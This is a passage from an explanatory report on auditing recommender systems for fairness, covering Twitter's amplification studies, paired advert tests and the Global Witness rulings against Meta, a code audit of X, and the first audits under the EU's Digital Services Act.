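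When the researchers measured each politician separately in the United States, Britain and Canada, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians share audiences. Suppose each party has two politicians, and ranking doubles each one's reach from 10 users to 20, an amplification of 100 percent. In party A, the same 10 users see both politicians on the chronological feed, but the ranked feed shows each politician to a separate group of 20. The party's reach rises from 10 to 40, an amplification of 300 percent. In party B, the two audiences don't overlap on either feed, so the party's reach rises from 20 to 40, an amplification of only 100 percent.

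Twitter published both results. A company that wanted its system to appear fair could have published only the result for individual politicians, and every number in its report would still have been accurate.

The company could not explain the gap between parties. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) examined posts from real users' feeds in February 2023, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and again found that right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from ranking. The difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for posting style, verification and attention from Musk. Auditors may disagree about whether these factors justify the difference. An auditor who thinks a ranking should not reward agitating posts or the owner's attention would still object.

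The political study has little to do with fairness between protected groups. Twitter came closest to auditing that in *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (Belli, Yee and colleagues, 2022). Twitter did not record users' race, so the researchers assigned tens of millions of American users to the counties where they logged in most often. They divided each user's views by the number of tweets and followers, then calculated the share of users in each county who were above the national median. They compared that share with the county's racial make-up in census data.

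Counties with a higher share of white residents had slightly fewer highly visible users. When the researchers gave more weight to counties with more Twitter users, a white share 10 points higher was associated with about 1.5 points fewer highly visible users. The paper's summary reports no significant link with the size of the Black population, but its table shows a small positive link, about 0.5 points, with a confidence interval entirely above zero. Readers can spot the inconsistency because Twitter published the table, along with the county data.

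The audit could not rule out discrimination. In a county with many Black residents, the highly visible users might all be white. Dividing by followers also ignores how each person gained those followers. If Twitter's suggestions of accounts to follow had favoured white users for years, the metric would not have shown that advantage.

### Careers, revenue and legal risk

Staff can end up ignoring unfairness without being told to if the company rewards them for other things. The engineers Yan and colleagues interviewed took turns on call to fix breakdowns in their recommenders, but they did not treat unfairness as that kind of emergency. One said that improving "important" metrics had more impact from the organisation's perspective. An auditor who recommends a fix that would make colleagues miss their targets may be asking them to risk their bonuses or promotions.

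Findings that embarrass the company can be even riskier. Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the SMACTR paper, left Google later in 2020, and Platformer describes her departure as forced.

Legal risk may discourage companies from checking their recommenders for unfairness. A written finding that a recommender disadvantages women could become evidence in court, and a company that found a gap and did not fix it looks worse than one that never measured it. Direct evidence of this motive is hard to find. Seven of Yan and colleagues' 11 interviewees said they were not given sensitive data such as race or gender, so they could not compare groups, but the concerns they described from their legal teams were mostly about privacy and human rights.

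A company gets limited protection from not checking its system for unfairness, because a claimant who measures the gap from outside can still bring a case for indirect discrimination. Checking can also help the company. Breeze, for example, reported its own suspicions and learned that equality law allowed it to correct its algorithm.

### Unpublished results and disbanded teams

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. Twitter, for example, described its original test of its image-cropping algorithm only after users complained. If companies publish mainly favourable results, the public record makes recommenders look fairer than they are. An unfavourable finding deserves more trust than a favourable one from the same company, because the company had a reason to hide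 it.

A company can also lose the staff who run its audits. Twitter's machine learning ethics team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, worked on the cropping study and ran the prize contest. Chowdhury told *Wired* that the team's work was put on hold because of Musk's impending takeover, according to Analytics Insight's *Musk Wanted Transparency in Twitter, Yet Fired the Team Behind It!* Some members hurried to publish what they had. About a week after Musk took charge in October 2022, Twitter dismissed all but one member of the team, according to former employees' accounts in *Wired*, summarised by Business Insider. Gizmodo found posts from about half a dozen members who said they had lost their jobs.

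Chowdhury thought critics mistook the scientific work of ethics teams for part of a "woke liberal agenda" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2023). Whatever the motive for the dismissals, the company lost people who had planned to investigate why its feed amplified the political right.

Other companies have broken up similar teams. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, split up a Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people, according to People Matters' *Meta dissolves its responsible innovation team in charge of making products ethical*. Meta said teams focused on specific issues could do such work better. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The work can continue after a reorganisation, but repeating an audit is much harder once the people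 who designed it have left.

### Meta's election study with academics

Working with outside researchers can make an internal study more credible. Before the 2020 US election, Meta partnered with academics led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) called the project the most comprehensive yet on social media in American democracy. Like Twitter's study of political tweets, the project concerned politics more than fairness between groups, but it shows what a company still controls when outsiders take part.

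One experiment replaced some users' ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. These users saw substantially different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

In 2024, Bagchi, Grabowicz and colleagues objected in *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, around the time of the election. If those measures made the ranked feed less misleading than usual, the experiment could still show how the ranked and chronological feeds differed that autumn, but it would be weaker evidence about Facebook's ordinary ranking.

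The company may also supply faulty data. In an earlier partnership, Social Science One, Meta took so long to provide data that major backers withdrew, and some of the data later turned out to be faulty. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* says the accidental error effectively ruined the research in progress. Academics who depend on a company for data may have no way to notice such a mistake.

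Switching off a ranked feed may not reveal all of its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues report an experiment they ran in 2023 without X's involvement. They paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, and 4,965 completed the study. Users who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed became more conservative on policy priorities and some current events, but those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed.

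A fairness audit can miss the lasting effects of past recommendations. Suppose a job site has steered recruiters towards men for years, and the recruiters have saved those men as contacts. If the auditor turns the recommender off for a month and men still get more interviews, the recommender may have contributed to the gap through those saved contacts.

### Which safeguards help

Auditors who work outside the development team face less pressure and bring different assumptions. The fairness teams in Yan and colleagues' study were separate from development, but most of the engineers could ignore their feedback, which sometimes concerned an outdated version of the system. Auditors also need to join early and have the authority to delay a launch.

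If auditors reported to the board, they could bypass the managers whose products they criticise. Raji and colleagues note that internal auditors in finance typically have unrestricted access to records and staff, and that the head of internal audit decides how much evidence they need. The case for having recommender auditors report to the board rests mainly on this analogy with finance. A board can protect auditors from a product manager, but it can do little against a new owner who controls the board.

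A written scope that fixes the metrics in advance can stop a company from picking ones that make its system look fair, but only if the company cannot quietly rewrite the scope. Someone outside the company should therefore hold a dated copy. In a study like Twitter's, the scope would have to specify whether the main result concerned parties or individual politicians. The company could still choose a test that is easy to pass, so the outsider should also check whether the metric detects the unfairness in an obviously unfair ranking.

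Outside reviewers who check the methods can catch a sample that is too small or a summary that contradicts its table, but they cannot catch errors in data they haven't seen. They should be able to compare a sample of the company's figures with its original logs, and the company should give them a record of every change to the system during the study.

The most direct way to deal with companies burying audit results is to require them to publish those results. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that required disclosure can push companies to confront biases they might otherwise overlook, though it does not guarantee accountability. Their argument about general-purpose AI also applies to recommenders. On its own, however, a duty to publish could backfire, because a company that must publish whatever it finds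 has a reason to look less closely. The law would also have to specify what the company must measure, for which groups and how precisely.

Even then, readers would have to trust the company's account of its own system. *Outsider Oversight* criticises laws and proposals that focus on audits the targeted companies commission, pay for and control. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) warns that without common standards, outsiders can hardly verify a claim that a system has been audited, whoever did the audit. In-house audits are very useful for finding problems early and fixing them, but a company's announcement that its system passed is weak evidence until someone independent can check it.

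## Audits by outsiders

Researchers, journalists and campaigners can check a recommender without the company's permission. They can open accounts on it, buy adverts, collect what it shows real users or read any code the company has published. The company often cannot tell such a test from ordinary use, so it has little chance to treat the auditor better than everyone else. But outsiders lack the records and controls that the company's own staff have.

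### Test accounts, donated data and public pages

To test whether a job site treats women differently, a researcher can open pairs of accounts that differ only in the stated sex, browse the same way with each and record the vacancies shown. If the lists for men and women differ clearly more than the lists for two identical accounts, the stated sex caused the extra difference. The test cannot show how much real women lose, because real users have years of history. Bekavac and Mayer cite a test of this kind that found a right-leaning bias in X's default feed during the 2024 US presidential election. The accounts were new, so the result applies best to people who have just joined.

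Data donated by users show what real people saw. Volunteers install a browser extension that records their feed, or ask the company for a copy of their data and pass it to the auditor. They can also state their ethnicity or religion, which gives the auditor labels the company may not have.

Donated data can reveal a gap between men and women but rarely its cause, because the men and women who volunteer also differ in their jobs, interests and past clicks. The samples are also usually small. With 500 volunteers from each of two groups, if one group's success rate were 5.0 percent, an auditor could reliably detect a lower rate in the other only if it were about 1.8 percent or less.

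Anyone can view some pages and use a program to collect them in bulk. Facebook's Ad Library lists adverts and, for some, the age and sex of the people who saw them. In 2019 the campaign group Global Witness used it to examine an advert for jobs at Facebook itself. Only 3 percent of the viewers were 55 or older, although nearly 20 percent of Facebook's British users were in that age group. The figures alone do not show whether Facebook had aimed the advert at younger people or its algorithm had selected them. Public pages also do not show how a feed ranks posts for a particular person.

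### Paired adverts

Advertisers and platforms both influence who sees an advert. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Facebook let advertisers of jobs and housing exclude people by traits such as sex and race. Facebook took two and a half years to remove that option, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021). But even when an advertiser excludes no one, Facebook's algorithm chooses who sees the advert.

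In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues developed a way to isolate that choice. They placed adverts that differed only in content, such as one for jobs in the lumber industry and one for jobs as supermarket cashiers. The adverts ran at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so they competed for the same people against the same rival advertisers.

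The researchers let the adverts run, then read the number of men and women reached from the reports Facebook gives every advertiser. To check whether a difference between two adverts could be due to chance, an auditor can calculate:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of women in the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the share of women in both audiences combined. Suppose two adverts reach 1,000 people each, including 560 women for one and 480 for the other. Then z is 3.6, above the usual threshold of 1.96.

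Measuring race was harder because Facebook did not report it. The researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, to upload lists of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. Facebook reported where each advert's viewers were, so the researchers could infer the viewers' race from their location. They then repeated the test with the locations swapped, so that they would not mistake a regional difference for a racial one.

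The researchers also looked for the cause of the skew. Facebook's algorithm might have been learning from differences in how men and women reacted to the pictures, so they made some pictures almost completely transparent. People saw a blank space, but software could still read the image. Adverts with stereotypically male pictures still reached more men than adverts with stereotypically female ones. Users could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's software must have analysed the images itself.

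In the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber job adverts was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, while the audience for supermarket cashier adverts was 85 percent female.

A paired test can prove that the platform's delivery skews an audience, but not that the skew is unjustified. Facebook could argue that more men than women have the skills for lumber work. Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann addressed this objection in the study covered by MIT Technology Review by pairing ads for jobs with the same requirements, such as delivering for Domino's and for Instacart. Most Domino's drivers were men and most Instacart drivers were women. Facebook's ad delivery reproduced that difference, but the researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

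A paired test may also fail to identify the cause of a difference. *Algorithmic Bias?*, a study of an advert for careers in science and technology, found that fewer women than men saw the advert, although women who saw it were more likely to click. A shortage of women on the platform did not explain the gap. The study attributed it to other advertisers bidding more for women's attention, which led an algorithm designed to minimise the cost of views to show the advert to more men.

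### The job-advert complaints against Meta

Global Witness used a simpler version of this method against Facebook's owner, Meta. In 2021 it posted real job adverts in Britain and let Facebook's algorithm choose who saw them. It later ran similar tests in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, South Africa and Britain. In the Dutch and French tests, it specified only that viewers be adults who lived in or had recently visited the country, according to Global Witness's *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023). It chose an advertising objective that has Facebook look for the people most likely to click on the link. The figures on who saw the adverts came from Facebook's own Ad Manager, according to CNN's *Facebook faces new allegations of gender discrimination* (2023).

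| Test | Job | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2021 | Mechanic | 96 percent men |
| Britain, 2021 | Nursery nurse | 95 percent women |
| Britain, 2021 | Pilot | 75 percent men |
| Britain, 2021 | Psychologist | 77 percent women |
| France | Pilot | 85 percent men |
| France | Childcare worker | 94 percent women |
| Six countries together | Mechanic | 91 percent men |
| Six countries together | Preschool teacher | 79 percent women |

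Assuming equal numbers of men and women used Facebook in Britain, a man there was 24 times as likely as a woman to see the mechanic advert. The six-country averages are harder to interpret because they include India, where far more men than women use Facebook. But that imbalance cannot explain why the preschool advert went mostly to women.

Global Witness first complained to Britain's equality and data protection regulators. Facebook replied that its system was meant to show people the adverts that would interest them most, and that it was reviewing the findings. In June 2023 Global Witness joined the Dutch organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French Fondation des Femmes in four further complaints to the equality and data protection authorities of both countries.

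Meta responded in 2023 that it did not allow advertisers to target job adverts by gender. This did not answer the complaint, because Global Witness had not targeted either sex, and the skew arose after the advertiser had made its choices. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports Meta's statement that its targeting restrictions applied in the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories, including the two where the complaints were pending.

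The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated against Facebook users on the basis of gender. The Institute treated the display of job adverts as a service under equality law. The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, says Global Witness's research was enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had to refute but did not. Meta acknowledged that its algorithm could use data on gender but did not disprove that this could promote stereotyping, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The Institute held that Meta had a duty to monitor how far its algorithm stereotyped people and to neutralise the effect.

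The French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Its *Rapport annuel d’activité 2025* (2026) describes the decision without naming the platform. The French results led the equality body to presume indirect discrimination against both sexes. Men were less likely to see adverts for jobs held mostly by women, and women were less likely to see adverts for jobs held mostly by men, which could put women at a greater disadvantage if those jobs paid better. The Défenseur des droits recommended that Meta take measures to ensure that its job advertising was not discriminatory, and gave it three months to report back. Meta replied, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," as quoted in NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*.

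The burden of proof decided both cases. The campaigners needed only evidence that made discrimination plausible, and Meta, which held the data, then had to rebut it. The campaigners did not have to explain how the algorithm worked or show that anyone at Meta intended to discriminate. This makes a cheap outside test much more powerful than it would be if the complainant had to prove everything. But because the rulings rest on Meta's failure to rebut a presumption, they do not establish how large the skew is across all job adverts in either country.

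Neither the Dutch Institute's rulings nor the Défenseur's decisions are binding, but if Meta ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur can issue a formal injunction and then publish a report naming the company. The French deadline passed in January 2026. The Défenseur's account of the case, published that April, mentions neither a response from Meta nor an injunction. After the Dutch ruling, Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann said they were open to working with Meta on a fairer system. Anyone with an advertiser's account could repeat the test to see whether the skew has narrowed.

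An equality body can also investigate an algorithm more directly. After an alert from the French data protection authority, the Défenseur brought in researchers to analyse the algorithms of a French platform that pays people for small online tasks. The investigation found that the platform discriminated by nationality, place of residence and bank location when recruiting workers. The researchers also showed that workers could lose points, and therefore income, because of the platform's opaque scoring, a particular risk for those who were already poor.

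### Reading X's code

Published code can reveal possible causes that can't be seen in a feed, but code audits are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one inspected source code, and that one did not concern a recommender. Their audit of X, from November 2026, covers a release of about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full.

They instead worked backwards from the finished feed. They first listed the features that X had described as live or new, such as Grok and the paid checkmark. Then they started at the code that assembles the feed and traced each feature back to the programs and data that supply it. They set aside code that the current feed never calls, and followed the remaining connections until they found the source or reached something X had not published. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help trace references between files, and checked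 every claim about the code themselves.

Ignoring unused code was important because X's release still contains old parts of its system, with 36 references to settings that no longer exist. An auditor who didn't check whether code was still in use might have accused X of hiding those settings, or of still giving advantages that it had switched off.

The trail left the published code at 13 points:

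| Missing from the release | What outsiders can see | What they cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Navi, the default ranking model | The request sent to it | How much a checkmark changes a score |
| Phoenix, an alternative ranking model | The request sent to it | Whether and how it ranks posts |
| The service that compares interests | The request sent to it | How shared interests affect ranking |
| Settings and data for reputation scores | The method | How reputation affects ranking |
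| Grok's prompts and model | The labels it returns | How it labels a post |
| Definitions of Grok's labels | Names | What counts as spam or as left-leaning |
| Identities of Grok's topic codes | The codes' use | Which topic each score refers to |
| The source of the "evergreen" list | A name | What earns a post extra routes to users |
| The contents of the evergreen video index | The request sent to it | Which older videos X can retrieve |
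| The source of non-blue verification marks | Names | Who receives them and why |
| The product behind the video carousel | A name | How X selects and ranks the videos |
| Live values of the 30 ranking weights | The method | Which reactions X rewards |
| Live on/off switches | The possible settings | Which parts are running |

These gaps cover most of what determines whose posts get seen. For example, X selects "evergreen" posts for extra ways of reaching users, but the release does not show who selects them or by what criteria, so an author whose posts are not selected could not find out why.

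When Grok's part of the system is switched on, it labels each post with 13 pieces of information, including whether the post is spam or low quality and which way it leans politically. The release includes the filters that act on some of these labels but not the reasoning behind the labels, so an auditor also cannot tell whether Grok is more likely to mistake one group's dialect for spam.

A comment in the code states that the political label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts it. But the code can record how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each viewer receives. That option is off by default, and outsiders cannot see whether X has turned it on or what X does with any records.

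Publishing Grok's prompts and model would help auditors, but to reproduce past decisions exactly they would also need the labels Grok gave to posts at the time. X stores the label from the first run and uses it whenever the post is a candidate for a feed, and a second run could produce a different label.

Even with a complete code release, outsiders could not confirm that the published version is the one running, or see from the code how different groups of users fared. Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the rewritten code that X published in January 2026. Their audit is most useful as a list of precise questions. For example, they suggest asking X for the evergreen list's selection criteria and a sample of the selected items.

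### How much access an auditor needs

Companies often resist giving auditors access to their models because it could expose trade secrets or personal data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much such access would help. They varied what the auditor could see inside a model, how many questions the auditor could ask it and how much computing power the auditor had. One of their tasks was to estimate a fairness gap:

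gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that give a yes-or-no prediction from five inputs, and deliberately gave them fairness gaps of different sizes. They then trained a second program, the auditor, on classifiers with known gaps and had it estimate the gaps of classifiers it had not seen. At the lowest level of access, the auditor received only predictions. Higher levels added the raw score behind each prediction and then the classifier's internal calculations, one layer at a time. The auditor could make between 4 and 100 queries. It had between 500 and 200,000 adjustable numbers, which served as a measure of computing power.

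Data and computing power mattered more than access to the classifier's internals. Asking more questions reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, as long as the auditor's program was reasonably large. Making that program larger reduced the error by 2 to 10 points, while more access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

The result makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can observe from outside. The number of outputs limits how precisely the auditor can measure the gap. With 50 yes-or-no answers per group and rates near 50 percent, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. With 5,000 answers per group, the margin falls to 2 points.

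Goyal and colleagues tested small classifiers, not recommenders. A recommender's output depends on each user's history and on the other items competing for a place in the list, so it is much harder to query with a representative set of inputs. The study also does not address how to identify causes. For example, collecting more ordinary feeds would not separate the effect of X's checkmark from the effects of other differences between people who buy it and people who don't.

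Access mattered much more when the company might cheat. In a second experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the auditor tried to detect whether a developer had answered a question with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many questions it asked. Seeing the raw scores and internal calculations helped. This is a reason to run secret tests alongside official ones. Auditors who are given a special connection to a company's system should compare its answers with those that ordinary accounts receive.

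### Researcher access under the DSA

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data that no test account can collect. Academics and researchers at non-profit organisations can ask a very large platform directly for data that anyone can already see on it. For internal data, researchers need approval from a national regulator. The detailed rules for access to internal data took effect on 29 October 2025.

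To get internal data, a researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, show that the data will be secure and promise to publish the results free of charge. The project must help people understand or reduce the systemic risks the DSA covers, which include discrimination. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it does not have the data or because access would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must suggest an alternative.

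A researcher could use this route to ask LinkedIn, which the EU has designated as a very large platform, how often recruiters see comparable men and women. It is less certain whether researchers can also obtain code. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the DSA neither mentions source code nor excludes it, and that regulators can already make platforms explain how their recommenders work.

The law does not cover smaller services such as the dating app Breeze. Campaigners such as Global Witness may also struggle to qualify for internal data if research is not their main purpose. Even when a researcher is approved, the platform may have no ethnicity labels, or privacy law may prevent it from sharing them.

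Platforms do not always give researchers the data access that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros for three breaches of the act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data. Outsiders will therefore still need methods that work without platforms' help.

### When the people affected choose the test

People who think a recommender has harmed them can choose what to test instead of waiting for a researcher to notice the problem. In December 2022 Real Women in Trucking, an organisation of female lorry drivers, complained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that Facebook steered job adverts by sex and age. The group took its evidence from Facebook's public advert library, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Job Ads Illegally Discriminate, Female Truckers Say* (2022).

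In one example from the law firm Gupta Wessler, women made up 6 percent of the audience for a truck-driving advert but 54 percent of Facebook users interested in finding a job. Dividing each sex's share of the audience by its share of those users shows that a woman looking for work got about 5 percent of the exposure a man got. People aged 55 or over made up 11 percent of the audience and 28 percent of the interested users, so they got about a third of the exposure younger people got.

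Facebook could object that most people looking for work cannot drive a lorry. A fairer comparison might cover only people with the right licence, or also those willing to train for one. Drivers are well placed to say which of these makes sense, so an auditor should involve them in choosing the comparison as well as in raising the complaint. The outcome of a complaint also depends on the authority that hears it, and the Commission has since told its staff to close pending disparate-impact cases.

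User-led audits work best when people can see the problem, as they could when Twitter's previews cropped faces out of photos. People can't see that a job advert was never shown to them. Even when discrimination is more visible, few people take action. In a French survey that the Défenseur des droits published in 2025, only 4 percent of those who said they had faced discrimination while looking for work had gone to an association, a lawyer, the Défenseur, the police or the courts. One victim in five had not realised at the time that it was discrimination.

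A group can overcome part of this problem by pooling what its members see. If 300 female drivers and 300 male drivers with the same licence recorded the job adverts they were shown for a month, they could discover a large gap between the sexes that none of them would notice alone. The drivers would decide which jobs and qualifications to compare, and a statistician would work out how small a gap the test could detect. As in any audit, they should settle both before anyone looks at the results.

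## Independent auditors hired by the company

Outsiders such as Global Witness can choose their own tests but rarely see a company's records, while the company's staff see the records but depend on the company for their jobs. In theory, hiring an independent auditor avoids both problems, because the company opens its systems to a separate firm, which signs the findings. The DSA requires such an audit of the largest platforms every year, and New York City requires one for some hiring software. Under both laws, the audited company chooses the auditor and must pay for the audit.

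### The yearly cycle under the DSA

The cycle starts with the company's own risk assessment. Article 34 of the DSA, formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (European Parliament and Council, 2022), requires the largest platforms to identify and assess the risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 then requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of companies covered, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*.

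Under Article 37 of the DSA, the company hires a firm to audit how well it has complied with its duties under the act. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. The company must give the auditor all the data the audit needs, including personal data, and access to its algorithms, test environments, staff and premises, which is more than any outside researcher gets.

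For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions. "Positive" means the company complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks on the benchmarks the company used. "Negative" means it did not comply. The auditor needs a high, though not absolute, level of confidence in each conclusion. If it cannot reach a conclusion, it must explain why. If the conclusion is "positive with comments" or "negative", the auditor can recommend measures, and the company must report how it will respond.

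A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A company that failed to publish a contact address would therefore get the same overall opinion as one that ignored discrimination, so readers need to look at the individual conclusions.

Article 37 also sets conditions for independence. The firm must not have done other work for the company on the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do any in the following 12. It may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. The company itself checks whether a firm meets these conditions. When the Commission consulted on its draft rules, the German think tank SNV complained in *Auditing platforms under the DSA* that the draft did not make clear how a platform should judge an auditor's independence.

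A firm that audits the company's accounts is still eligible to carry out its DSA audit. EY, for example, has long audited the accounts of Alphabet and Meta, and it also carried out the first DSA audits of their platforms YouTube, Facebook and Instagram.

### How much of this concerns fairness

Only a small part of Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act concerns fairness. The article lists four classes of risk, one of which is harm to fundamental rights. Non-discrimination is one of seven rights named in that class, alongside rights such as privacy and freedom of expression. The article does not specify which groups a company should compare or require anyone to calculate a gap between them.

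Under the audit rules, auditors who use samples should make sure, where appropriate, that the samples represent minorities and vulnerable groups. Auditors must also examine whether the company tested its assumptions about each risk with the people most affected. With these rules and their access, auditors could measure differences in exposure on the company's own data, but they have to test an algorithm only if they have reasonable doubts about compliance or consider a test necessary.

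The duties specific to recommenders concern information and choice. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language and, where users have several options, to let them switch easily. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option not based on profiling. A job site could comply with both articles and still show women's profiles to recruiters 20 percent less often than men's.

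Article 26's ban on using sensitive data to target adverts comes closer to protecting groups, but it covers only the GDPR's special categories, which do not include sex. It also restricts the data used for targeting and does not govern who sees an advert. Global Witness's job adverts targeted neither sex, yet most of them reached mainly one. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports that EY, in its audit of this ban at Facebook and Instagram, noted that contracts made the data controller responsible for the data used in an advertiser's campaign. Reading a contract could not have revealed the skew in who saw Global Witness's adverts.

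### What the first auditors tested

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed the conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 for the DSA Observatory, a research group at the University of Amsterdam. Most were positive or positive with comments, and only X received negative ones. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no conclusion because the Commission was already investigating them.

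Auditors mostly checked procedures, looking at whether a company had documented a process for assessing risks and linked each risk to a countermeasure. For YouTube, EY inspected the criteria and thresholds behind the company's risk scores. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, could not tell from the report whether EY had questioned those criteria or made its own estimate. If a company rated the risk of discrimination as low because nobody had complained, a procedural check could confirm only that the company had followed its scoring method.

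The audits of Articles 27 and 38 varied more. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, compared how auditors checked whether users could control their recommendations, and Solarova and colleagues later studied four of the reports in detail:

| Service | Auditor | Reported check |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Confirmed that the control existed and was easy to reach |
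| Pinterest | EY | Read documentation and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters |
| Snapchat | EY | Checked whether a sample of recommenders had passed the company's own testing and approval process |
| TikTok | KPMG | Could not get enough evidence about all the changes made during the year |
| X | FTI Consulting | Planned substantive tests but lacked the audit resources to run them |

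EY checked the same rule in at least four ways for different clients. It reported looking at the recommender's output only in its YouTube audit, and it did not publish how much the recommendations changed. The size of the change matters because a setting that replaced one video in a hundred would still "influence" the results.

The auditors also accepted different definitions of the same phrase. Pinterest took "directly and easily accessible" to mean a pop-up that users could reach with one click, while Snap took it to mean tools available to all users. EY's agreement with Meta left the interpretation of the law to Meta, and Holznagel found no place in the Facebook report where EY challenged one of Meta's definitions. According to campaigners, users had to keep reselecting the unprofiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram, a problem EY did not mention.

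Documents can also give a false picture of a recommender. Solarova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as its reason for 34 percent of the videos it showed to certain test accounts, though those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who only checked that TikTok explained its recommendations in plain language would have passed that explanation.

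Companies seem to have fared worse when their auditors admitted uncertainty. KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that it could not verify something, while EY gave YouTube positive ones based on claims that it did not support with published figures. If that pattern holds, an auditor who wants to keep a client happy has a reason to test less and express fewer doubts. The sample is small, though, and Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports. The confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

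In its YouTube report, EY gives no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms, partly because algorithms may carry the biases of the people who programmed them. KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording. Lawyers may have written this disclaimer as a routine precaution, since EY did inspect some code. But it is the most damaging passage for a fairness audit, because a positive conclusion with this disclaimer cannot support a claim that the recommender treats groups fairly.

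### X replaces its auditor

Unlike the other firms in the first round, FTI Consulting reached conclusions on duties that the Commission was investigating. The Commission had opened its investigation of X in December 2023. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of its data-related risks but never provided it.

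FTI also criticised X's handling of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had listed the policy only as a protection against harm, but FTI expected X to consider that the policy could also cause harm. This makes sense for fairness, since the policy deliberately reduces some authors' exposure. If X's software mistook one group's dialect for abuse more often than another's, that group would lose readers even if none of its posts were removed.

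X declined to act on the recommendations about its risk assessment, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might reach a different view. It hired BDO for the second round, in 2025. Of the 19 services in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members also include EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group had advised auditors in many cases not to give a conclusion on a duty the Commission was investigating, because the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds no basis in Article 37 for skipping these duties. The argument for skipping them is also weak, because auditors can turn out to be wrong about any duty, and an open investigation is a reason to examine a duty more closely.

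BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 requirements. BDO did not test ten of them, including those on assessing and reducing risks, because of the Commission's investigation. Another 14 had no activity to test during the year, so BDO examined only how X had designed its procedures. It rated the remaining 51 positive or positive with comments.

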